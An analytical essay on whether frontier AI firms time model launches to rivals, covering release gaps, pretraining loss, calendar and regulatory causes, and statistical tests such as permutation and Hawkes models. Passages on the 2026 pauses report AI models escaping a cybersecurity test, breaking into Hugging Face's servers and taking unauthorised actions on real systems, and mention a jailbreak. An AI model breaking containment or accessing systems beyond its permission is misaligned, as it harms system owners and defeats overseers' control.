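A follower that copies the leader after a fixed delay should look different from one that stays a fixed number of points behind when progress speeds up. Suppose a follower copies the leader with a delay of four months. If the leader gains 8 points a year, the gap is 2.7 points, and if the leader speeds up to 15 points a year, the gap grows to 5 points but is still four months long. Now suppose the follower does its own research and is always 5 points behind because it has fewer chips. The same acceleration shortens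 the gap from seven and a half months to four, even though the follower is still 5 points behind. A researcher would therefore want the gap for each year in both months and points, because an average over several years can't separate the two cases.

Firms can also adopt the same new method at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the leading laboratories. Followers that adopt such a method quickly may catch up for a while, even if none of them changed its plans because of a rival. Researchers who move between firms or publish their results can spread a method without any firm deliberately copying another's product.

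### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Rankings still depend on launches, because outsiders normally can't test a model before its developer releases it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a metric that a laboratory can calculate as soon as it has trained a base model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's results and asked other developers to publish theirs.

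The measure is how well a base model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Pachocki also calls the loss "log-perplexity". A lower loss is better. On OpenAI's main test, which uses its own internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

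A base model's loss is useful for studying a race because a firm can't change it by moving a launch. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a month earlier to get ahead of Anthropic, its release intervals would have changed but the base model's loss would not. Loss results from several laboratories could show whether training sped up after a rival's breakthrough, but they would need to be dated by when each model finished pretraining, since firms can move release dates.

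A base model's loss can miss much of a firm's progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 28 points, mostly because of post-training and reasoning, which the loss of a base model doesn't capture. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell steeply. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Such investments take a long time to produce results, so if rivalry with other firms contributed, it probably did so well before 2026.

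Losses are difficult to compare between firms because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into three tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another divides it into four with a loss of 0.6 each. Both totals are 2.4, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second has a lower average loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the passage in bytes avoids this problem. The firms would also need to use the same test passages, and none of them could have trained on those passages.

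Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's passages, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their results too, but noted that securities law made such disclosures risky for Anthropic during the quiet period after its stock-market listing, which lasted until 14 December.

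The loss also has an unknown minimum above zero, because nobody can predict every token with certainty. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13 percent of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. The published loss could therefore fall at a constant rate even while progress is accelerating.

Pachocki's purpose was to slow the race rather than measure it. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the proposal. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the results also shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A rival that learned it was only slightly behind might well speed up.

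## Calendar and supply causes of clustered releases

A shared cause can lead two firms to launch models at about the same time, even if neither is paying attention to the other. But each kind of cause should produce its own pattern in the release dates, and some of the records that would show it are public.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Data that would measure it | How a counter-launch differs |
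|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | The host launches at its own event, and the launch moves when the event moves | Event dates, and when the host announced them | A rival launches beside an event it doesn't run |
| Share offerings and results | A firm launches shortly before its own offering or results | Filings and results calendars | A rival launches shortly before another firm's offering |
| Weekdays and hours | A firm keeps to the same day and hour even when no rival launches | Time stamps on the firms' posts | The firm breaks its habit to match a rival |
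| Year-end holidays | Firms in one country go quiet together, with busy weeks before and after | Several years of dates, split by country | The firm follows its rival's dates in ordinary months too |
| Chips and data centres | Firms with the same supplier launch in the same quarter, but rarely on the same day | Delivery and opening dates | The dates match to within days, whatever chips the firms use |
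| Shared techniques | Models that use the new method arrive over several months | Each model's method, and when the method became known | Any finished model can move, whatever its method |
| Pauses | A quiet period, then a burst of delayed launches | Dates of the pauses, and the launch dates planned before them | The firm picks its new date by its rival's launch, not by when the pause ends |
| Government review | Launches follow clearance, and only for models under review | Submission and clearance dates | The firm holds a cleared model until its rival launches |

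### Conferences, share offerings and results

Google often announces models at its developer conference, I/O, which opened on 14 May 2024, 20 May 2025 and 19 May 2026. Thomas and colleagues list the 2026 opening day as the release date of Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI makes similar use of DevDay, its autumn developer conference. OpenAI opened GPT-5 Pro to developers at the 2025 event and launched GPT-6.1 Sol at the 2026 event, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. It did not release the larger GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had halted over safety problems. A conference can therefore set the date of a launch even when the firm has to change what it launches.

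Conferences can also fall close together. Anthropic released Claude 4 at its own developer conference on 22 May 2025, two days after Google I/O opened. To explain the timing of such releases, a researcher would have to examine how the two conferences were scheduled months earlier.

Cloud companies have their own events. Amazon announced Nova 2 on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, its cloud division's annual conference, and Mistral released Large 3 the same day. Amazon sells access to Mistral's models, so the two firms may have coordinated. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, also took place that week. Research conferences probably affect product launches less, since a laboratory can present a paper without releasing a model, but a firm hoping to recruit researchers there might want something new to show them.

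A firm about to sell shares has reason to show investors a strong model, whatever its rivals are doing. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a few weeks before its expected stock-market debut. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing date given in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* (Wright, 2026). Quarterly results seem to matter less. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies for almost all of this period and did not have to publish any. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did, but Google released Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the weeks after Alphabet reported results, too late to improve how investors received them.

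### Weekdays and hours

The 20 launches that Thomas and colleagues list show roughly which weekdays firms favor. Four of the listed dates differ by a day from the firms' own, perhaps because the researchers used dates from OpenRouter, the service they used to run the models. With those four corrected, ten of the 20 launches fell on a Thursday, five on a Tuesday and none on a weekend. If firms picked working days at random, there would be only about a 1.3 percent chance of any one weekday getting ten or more of the 20 launches.

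In the corrected list, 30 percent of launch pairs share a weekday, compared with the 20 percent expected if firms chose weekdays at random. In the earlier example of four firms with ten launches each, this weekday preference alone would raise the expected number of same-day pairs from 2.4 to 3.6 a year. The effect disappears in the uncorrected dates, which place only six launches on a Thursday and give a matching share of 19.5 percent.

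Weekday habits also make the best-known same-day launch less surprising. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on Thursday, 5 February 2026. Five of OpenAI's six launches on the list were on Thursdays, as were two of Anthropic's five, excluding Opus 4.6. If both firms had already settled on that week and chosen the day by their usual habits, they would have picked the same day about 37 percent of the time.

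But these weekday habits don't last, so an estimate from one year may be wrong for the next. Of ten later launches by the two firms, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, six fell on a Tuesday and only two on a Thursday.

### Year-end holidays

Thomas and colleagues point out that the longest gap between launches on their list, from 17 December to 4 February, fell in the winter break of 2025–26. Six of the 20 launches came in the five weeks up to 17 December and five in the month after the gap ended, so these two short periods contain more than half of the launches on a ten-month list. One would expect this pattern if teams hurried to finish before the holidays and then needed some weeks to get going again.

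The holidays probably don't explain the whole gap, because it lasted seven weeks and most staff are away for only one or two. The same list also has intervals of 43 and 45 days in late summer and autumn 2025, when there was no comparable holiday. Two Chinese firms released models during the gap, Zhipu with GLM-4.7 on 22 December and Moonshot with Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. Chinese firms take their long break at Lunar New Year, so these releases fit a holiday effect limited to American firms, but one winter is too little evidence to confirm it.

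### Chips and shared techniques

Nvidia sells each new generation of AI chips to many firms over the same few quarters, and several large data centres may open around the same time. Firms that gain computing power at about the same time may also finish their next models close together. But training takes months and its length varies, so the launches would spread out.

Suppose two firms receive new chips on the same day, and the time each takes to launch a model varies independently with a standard deviation of 30 days. The gap between their launches has a standard deviation of 30 × √2, or about 42 days. They would launch within a week of each other about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for two launches at random times in a year. Half the time, the launches would be more than four weeks apart, and less than 1 percent of the time they would fall on the same day. Chip deliveries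 could therefore help explain why releases cluster within a quarter, but they hardly explain same-day releases.

Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. If Nvidia's deliveries caused a cluster of releases, Google should be less likely to release a model during it than firms that depend on Nvidia. Testing this requires delivery dates, which firms rarely publish.

A new technique can also cluster releases as it spreads between firms. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November, and Google released an experimental one on 19 December. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed on 20 January 2025, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. These releases came between 69 days (DeepSeek's preview) and 194 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) after o1-preview.

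Those firms were arguably responding to a rival, since o1-preview showed that the method worked. But they might have adopted it just as quickly if a university had demonstrated it. Race intensity includes a firm's decision to build something faster, but not its learning what to build. The spread over four months also looks like firms learning a method at different speeds, though that can't explain why R1 and k1.5 came out within about an hour of each other.

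### Government review in 2026

In June 2026 the US government changed the dates of several launches. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the government restricted it because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take its models offline.

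GPT-5.6 was the first model that the US government asked an American AI company to restrict before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI announced it on 26 June and gave access to only around 20 approved organisations. The same day, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its safeguards, to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. A list that counts the restored access to Mythos 5 as a launch would show two launches on the same day, but government decisions shaped both events, and neither firm was necessarily watching the other.

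Government clearance can also give a rival a date to aim at. The Commerce Department approved GPT-5.6's wider release, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI announced the date late on Tuesday 7 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Overnight, Musk said Grok 4.5 would soon be available to the public, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported. The government largely determined OpenAI's date, while Musk may have been responding to that date or announcing a launch he had already planned.

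The government's voluntary scheme for early access could affect many more launches. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the access period of up to 30 days comes before release to trusted partners, which may come before public release, and the June order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the test metrics or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

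A review of fixed length wouldn't make launches cluster. If two firms planned to launch on 5 and 19 August and each had to wait 30 days, they would launch on 4 and 18 September, still two weeks apart. Launches cluster when officials clear several models at once. If the common clearance date is T, each firm launches on

max(planned date, T),

so two models planned for 5 and 19 August would both come out on 21 September if officials cleared them that day. Submission and clearance dates would show which of these happened, but the government has them and outsiders do not.

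The White House plan to vet AI models would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), so open models would serve as a comparison group. If closed American models began to cluster after the scheme started and open ones did not, review would be a likely cause. Review would also make it harder to bring a launch forward, though a firm could still hold a cleared model and release it when a rival launched.

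### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident, and had held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes these steps as slowing the release. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued during the pauses, according to Fortune (2026).

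Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests of them, and that it had also paused some training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

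The pauses may have held both models back, and the firms then released them together. The intervals fit this hypothesis, because both firms waited longer than Segreto's averages for 2026. Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6's public launch, compared with an average of 35 days for OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 came 39 days after Opus 5, compared with an average of 29 for Anthropic.

The case that pauses delayed a launch is much stronger for Astra than for Fable 5.1. OpenAI publicly tied Astra's preparation to its safety work, whereas Anthropic's pauses mainly concerned cyber evaluations and may not have delayed Fable 5.1. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for later versions, so it did not affect a launch six days later. Each firm also decided for itself when to resume, and without a common end date, separate pauses can push launches apart as easily as together. Two intervals somewhat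 above average are unremarkable, since Anthropic's Opus models came out about every two months that year.

There are other explanations for a quiet August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the firms had no formal agreement. He also considered whether they were short of computing power, trying to cut spending before going public, or trying to keep competitors out. A shortage of computing power or spending cuts would delay launches even if the firms had no safety concerns.

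At the end of September, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models after further incidents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The effect on release dates is clearer here, because OpenAI spent a month reworking GPT-6.1 Astra, which pushed its next flagship launch into November, when Anthropic and Google also released models. TecAdmin also lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

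The delay did not necessarily add to the clustering, though. If OpenAI had launched its flagship in mid-October, the launch would have come close to the release of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to customers on 13 October. With so many releases, a delay mostly changes which rival releases a launch is close to.

### Launching beside a rival's event

The hardest case is a firm that deliberately times a launch to a rival's scheduled event. The event then explains the date, but only because the firm was competing with it. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, the day before Google's 2024 I/O conference, may be an example. OpenAI released a flagship about every 103 days that year, so a launch unrelated to the conference had only about a 3 percent chance of falling within a day of its opening. But a launch near many other events would also have looked deliberate afterwards. With ten such events in a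 year, the chance of landing within a day of at least one would be about 25 percent. The pattern also did not recur in 2026, when OpenAI launched no main model within three weeks of I/O.

A researcher who discards every launch near a conference as a calendar effect would also discard launches that firms deliberately timed to compete with a rival's event. It is better to treat the host's launches separately from other firms' launches. Hosting I/O explains why Google launched there, but OpenAI's launch the day before needs another explanation. It would help to know whether OpenAI set its date after Google announced the conference. It would also help to know whether other firms tend to launch just before such events rather than just after, since a firm that wants to take attention from an event gains more by going first.

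Anthropic's share offering was also a known event. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before the expected listing, and Wright argues that OpenAI badly needed to impress users, but does not claim that it chose the date for that reason. OpenAI's product lead, Thibault Sottiaux, wrote that his team had made many changes in the last three or four days, after outside reviewers had received the model. Dan Shipper, one of those reviewers, replied that OpenAI had not told his company there was anything new to test. Such late changes suggest that OpenAI had a fixed date and preferred to keep it rather than wait for new reviews. They don't show whether it chose the date because of Anthropic's listing, its own plans or something else. If OpenAI did hope to draw investors' attention away from Anthropic, it failed with some of the reviewers, including Matt Shumer, who called the release a gift to Anthropic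 just before its offering.

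## Statistical tests for reactive timing

A statistical test of reactive timing compares actual release dates with the dates expected if firms ignored each other. As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for AI launches, though a few papers come close.

### The nearest published work

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose products improve the longer they wait to release them. The first to release gets a larger market share, so each has a reason to release slightly before the other. Qi concludes that both release at the same early moment, and predicts that real launches will cluster. The paper's best example is November 2025, when Qi counts four frontier models released within six days: Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Qi does not estimate how often chance would produce such a cluster, and leaves a test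 to later research.

The four launches actually spanned about 12 days, from GPT-5.1 on 12 or 13 November to Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Segreto's list has 24 flagship releases in 2025. If they had fallen at random through the year, each run of four consecutive releases would have had about a 5 percent chance of fitting into 12 days. There are 21 such runs, so we would expect about one cluster this tight per year. If seven firms release equally often, requiring four different firms cuts this to about one every three years, so the cluster is only mildly surprising.

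It is also doubtful that the model predicts clusters. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. A firm that releases at the same early moment as its rival earns about 0.15, while one that lets the rival release first and releases later earns about 0.21. A firm should therefore prefer to wait, which would produce one early release and one late one. Qi's extension to firms of unequal speed has this same pattern.

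Other theoretical work is also inconclusive. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) explains quiet periods followed by bursts of small updates as the best policy for a single firm managing its own reputation, so a burst needn't be a response to a rival.

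Most studies that use real release dates examine what happened after a launch. Borri and colleagues looked at stock returns, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues at opinions on Reddit. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 to study whether regulation delayed them in Europe. That dataset could be a good starting point for a test of rivalry, since it covers four firms over eight years.

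### Shared days expected by chance

OpenAI and Anthropic are the natural pair to test first. The period from 1 January to 18 November 2026 has 322 days (46 weeks), of which 230 are weekdays. Amar Ujala counts 14 OpenAI models in that time, but they came out on only ten dates. Anthropic released models to the public on 12 dates. The table combines dates from Epoch AI, Evertune's tracker, TecAdmin and the launches described earlier, and uses the general availability date for GPT-5.6.

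| Firm | Tuesdays | Thursdays | Other weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 March, 22 September, 29 September, 17 November | 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July, 3 September | – |
| Anthropic | 17 February, 9 June, 30 June, 1 September, 22 September | 5 February, 16 April, 28 May | 24 July, 28 September, 7 October, 9 November |

The exact date of the tenth OpenAI release, GPT-6.1 Terra, is missing. Amar Ujala places it in the six weeks from 7 October. It isn't on TecAdmin's list for November, so it probably came out in October.

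The known dates include two shared days, 5 February and 22 September. If both firms had picked weekdays at random, the expected number would be

10 × 12 / 230 = 0.52.

The chance of no shared day is (218/230) × (217/229) × … × (209/221), or 58 percent, with one factor for each OpenAI launch. The chance of exactly one is 33 percent, which leaves 9 percent for two or more. That is unusual, but it does not meet the conventional 5 percent standard for ruling out chance.

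The firms don't pick weekdays at random, though. If they launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, there would be 138 possible days, the expected number would rise to 0.87, and the chance of two or more would be 21 percent. This goes slightly too far, since Anthropic launched three times on a Monday or Friday. A better estimate uses each firm's own weekdays. The period has 46 Tuesdays and 46 Thursdays, so the nine known OpenAI dates give

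(4 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 46 = 0.76

expected shared days, and a 17 percent chance of two or more.

Wider windows and more rivals make coincidences much more common. Amar Ujala counts 30 models from OpenAI's three rivals: 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. A window running from three days before an OpenAI launch to three days after it covers 7 of the period's 322 days. If the rivals released their models at random times, all 30 releases would miss that window with probability (315/322)³⁰, or 52 percent. Any OpenAI launch would therefore have about a 48 percent chance of a rival release within three days.

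| Window around a launch | Chance of at least one of 30 rival releases |
|---|---|
| Same day | 9% |
| One day either side | 24% |
| Three days either side | 48% |
| Seven days either side | 76% |

These figures are somewhat too high because they treat each model as a separate launch. If the 30 models came out on 25 dates, the 48 percent would fall to 42 percent. Even so, a journalist who checks the week before and the week after each OpenAI launch will find a rival launch in most cases, whatever OpenAI intended.

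### A permutation test

The calculations above ignore the spacing of each firm's launches. A firm that has just released a flagship rarely releases another the next day, and it may follow with cheaper versions a few weeks later. A permutation test accounts for this spacing by rearranging the real dates instead of drawing new ones at random. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it could work as follows.

1. Decide what to count before looking at the result. Here it is the number of shared days.
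2. Leave Anthropic's dates alone and move all of OpenAI's by the same number of whole weeks. Any launch pushed past 18 November re-enters at the start of January.
3. Count the shared days in the new calendar.
4. Repeat for all 46 possible shifts, including no shift. The share of calendars with at least as many shared days as the real one is the test's p-value, which estimates how easily such a result could arise if the two schedules were unrelated.

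Moving all the launches together by whole weeks keeps each launch on its weekday and preserves the intervals between launches, except for the one that wraps around the ends of the period.

With the nine known OpenAI dates, ten of the 46 calendars have two or more shared days, so the p-value is 22 percent. One calendar has more shared days than the real one, which has two. It moves every OpenAI launch four weeks earlier and has three days in common with Anthropic: 5 February, 17 February and 1 September. Counting launches within three days of each other gives a similar result. The real calendar has four such pairs, and 11 of the 46 calendars have four or more.

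This conclusion is unreliable because it could change with GPT-6.1 Terra's missing release date or with what counts as a launch. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. If Terra came out that day too, the real count of shared days would be three and only two of the 46 calendars would match it, for a p-value of 4 percent. OpenAI also began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface on 7 October, so counting interface changes as launches would give a third shared day even without Terra.

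The test also assumes that launches were equally likely throughout the year. Each firm launched three times in September, possibly because of the summer's pauses. Sliding OpenAI's calendar by several months breaks up that overlap, which could make the real calendar look more unusual than it is. Shifting launches by only a week or two would preserve busy seasons but leave very few calendars to compare. Shuffling the intervals between a firm's launches, and keeping only the shuffles with the right number of launches on each weekday, would give many more calendars but lose more of the seasonal pattern.

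### Hawkes models

A permutation test shows whether launches coincide too often but not who responds to whom, or for how long. A Hawkes model tries to estimate both. *Estimating Product Cannibalisation in Wholesale using Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Inhibition* (2022) describes the basic type as suited to events that come in bursts, where each event makes another more likely soon afterwards. For several firms, the rate at which firm i launches at time t is

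λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Σ_{tⱼ<t} αᵢⱼ exp(−β(t − tⱼ)).

The base rate μᵢ(t) is how often firm i would launch without influence from earlier launches. The sums run over every earlier launch, at time tⱼ, by every firm j. Each launch raises firm i's rate by αᵢⱼ at first, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β. If αᵢⱼ is zero, firm i doesn't respond to firm j. α₁₂ can differ from α₂₁, so firm 1 may respond to firm 2 even if firm 2 doesn't respond to firm 1.

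Suppose OpenAI's base rate is 0.03 launches a day, or about ten in 322 days. Suppose also that each Anthropic launch raises that rate by α = 0.03, and that the increase decays at a rate of β = 0.2 a day. When Anthropic launches, OpenAI's rate doubles to 0.06 launches a day, and the increase then halves every three and a half days. Over time, each Anthropic launch adds α/β = 0.15 OpenAI launches, or about one for every seven Anthropic launches.

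*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) applies such a model to AI patents in eight areas of technology and adds a term that lets the public's response affect the rate of new patents. It requires α to be zero or more, which would be a mistake for launches because some firms may avoid their rivals' launch dates. *Modeling Adoption and Usage of Competing Products* (2014) allows negative values, so using one product can make a person less likely to use its competitor for a while.

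A more serious problem is that a shared shock can look just like α. Suppose neither of two firms watches the other, but one week in ten is favourable to both, perhaps because a government review has ended. In those weeks each firm launches at a rate of 0.12 a day, and otherwise at 0.02. The average is 0.03. If firm A launches, there is a 0.1 × 0.12 / 0.03 = 40 percent chance that this is a favourable week, so firm B's expected rate that week is

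0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.06.

B's rate doubles around A's launches, as in the example with a real reaction. Fitting a model with a constant μ would give a positive α.

Researchers can account for shared causes in the base rate μᵢ(t), for instance by letting it vary with conferences, holidays and clearance dates. This works only for causes whose dates the researcher knows. The base rate must also rise over time. Segreto found much shorter intervals in 2026 than in 2023, and a constant μ fitted to all four years would cause many of the recent launches to be classified as reactions simply because they are close together.

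The formula also fits counter-launches badly, because it models a reaction as an extra launch, while a counter-launch moves an existing one. The sum includes only earlier launches, so two releases recorded under the same date don't affect each other. If the list gives dates without hours, the formula would therefore miss any reaction on 5 February and 22 September, the two cases that prompted the question.

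Anticipation is even harder to handle. If OpenAI launches first because it expects a launch by Anthropic, the model would wrongly estimate that Anthropic responds to OpenAI. Firms could plausibly learn of launches in advance, since even the public tries to. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes people guessing the date of OpenAI's Astra from an employee's post, some of them using numerology. In the week of 9 November, Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* told readers to expect GPT-6.2 soon, and it came out on the 17th. Dating each launch from the first credible report instead of the release would help, but firms may have heard before the press did.

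### Better ways to identify a reaction

The best evidence would come from cases where something moved one firm's date and could not have moved the other's directly.

To test whether rivals tend to launch just before a firm's conferences, a researcher could list every firm's events at the start of the year and count rival launches in the three days before and after each one. The count after the event serves as a comparison, because a busy season should raise both. But with ten events a year and a rival that launches 12 times, about one of those launches would fall within three days before an event by chance. The rival would need four such launches in a year for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

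A revised release date is more informative, because rivals that were timing their launches to the delayed firm should change their dates too. The US government's delay of GPT-5.6 is a good candidate for this test, since OpenAI's rivals did not cause it. As with DeepSeek V4, the test would need the rivals' planned dates from before they heard of the delay.

DeepSeek's delay is less suitable because it may itself have been a reaction to rivals' releases. *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) considers two explanations. The model may simply have been late, or DeepSeek may have seen how strong its rivals' new models were and decided to wait. In the second case, comparing rivals' release dates before and after the delay would mix up cause and effect.

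Unexpected launches avoid the problem of anticipation because rivals can't prepare for a date they don't know. If rivals launch more models in the days after such a launch than in the days before, the excess should be a response to it. In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Opus 5 overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that US laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments. It finds the sequence consistent with this but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

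The timing alone is weak evidence that Opus 5 was a response to another firm's launch. Anthropic launched on 12 dates in 322 days, so the chance that it would launch in any eight-day period was about 26 percent. If a release by any of the four big US firms had counted as the response, the chance would have been about 67 percent. Opus 5 also fitted the Opus line's usual interval of about two months. In a fair test, researchers would use earlier press coverage to decide which launches were unexpected, and would decide which firms might respond, before checking which releases followed.

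When two firms launch on the same day, the hours of their launches could help show whether one reacted to the other. An analyst would first find each firm's usual hour from days when no rival launched, then check whether the firm departed from it on shared days. A short gap between launches isn't enough, because if both firms post at random times between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. in San Francisco, two launches on the same day will be less than an hour apart 44 percent of the time. A firm that had always posted at 10 a.m. but then posted at 3 p.m., just after a rival, would be better evidence. But 2026 has only two shared days, so there is very little to compare.

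Buhai's theory predicts that a firm publishes fewer test results and safety notes just before a major release. If this is right, researchers could also check when this quiet period began. A quiet period that began before the rival's launch would suggest that the firm had already chosen to release soon, and a release with no quiet period might have been hurried. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI firms either.

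### Small samples and choices made afterwards

Failure to find a reaction in these data is weak evidence that none occurred, because the tests would miss most reactions of a realistic size. Suppose OpenAI had deliberately matched two of Anthropic's 12 dates and scheduled its other eight launches independently. On the simplest weekday baseline, two shared days have a 9 percent probability by chance and three have about 1 percent, so only three would be significant at the 5 percent level. OpenAI would reach three only if another launch happened to fall on one of Anthropic's dates, which would happen about 30 percent of the time.

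The Hawkes example has the same difficulty. With no reaction, the expected number of OpenAI launches in the 12 weeks after Anthropic's launches is about 2.6. If each Anthropic launch initially doubled OpenAI's launch rate, as in the example, the expected number would be about 4. Rejecting chance would require six or more, which would happen only about one time in five even with the reaction. Detecting such an effect 80 percent of the time would require around 130 Anthropic launches, which would take about ten years at the 2026 rate.

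Adding firms gives researchers more data but also more chances of a false positive. Four firms make six pairs, and if each pair has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26 percent. Eight firms make 28 pairs, which raises the chance to 76 percent. Both figures treat the pairs as independent, which isn't quite true. The usual correction for six pairs is to require a p-value below 0.8 percent for each, but the sliding test can't produce one below 1/46, or 2.2 percent, so no pair could pass. A single test of all the pairs together is more sensible, though pairs that avoid each other's release dates could then cancel out pairs that match them.

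Choosing the window after seeing the dates is just as dangerous. Someone who tries windows of the same day, one day, three days and a week, then reports the most striking result, has run four tests. Quite different windows can also be justified. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports a finding by Vercel, whose service connects software to many AI models, that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. A firm might therefore respond to a rival's success a month later, which a three-day window would miss. Clubic points out that Vercel's customers can switch models unusually easily, so other customers may take longer.

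Even when a window is chosen in advance, results can depend on its exact cutoff. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of whether academic papers test outdated models, committed in advance to comparing related models released within 90 days of each other. By OpenAI's own release date, one pair involving GPT-4 was 91 days apart. Changing only that date lowered the median difference in capability from 12.6 points on the ECI to 8.5. The main result held, but a study of launches has far fewer observations than the roughly 4,000 papers in that comparison, so reporting several windows, all named in advance, would be wise.

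Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a method in advance for research with language models, and the same practice would suit studies of launch timing. A researcher could publish the list of firms, the rule for what counts as a launch, the window and the test, and then apply them only to launches from 2027 onwards. This would prevent the researcher from testing for a pattern on the same launches that suggested it.

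## Reporting, court records and insider accounts of why launches were timed

Statistical tests can show that two firms' launches coincide unusually often, but only people inside a firm know why it chose a date and what it had planned before. Some of these insiders have talked to journalists, and a few have testified in court. They have made two kinds of claim: that a firm moved a launch because of a rival, and that it cut testing to meet a date. The evidence for one is often much better than for the other.

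### ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that the company did so mainly to keep other companies from upstaging it, as Willison noted in a blog post with the same headline as the newspaper's article, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*.

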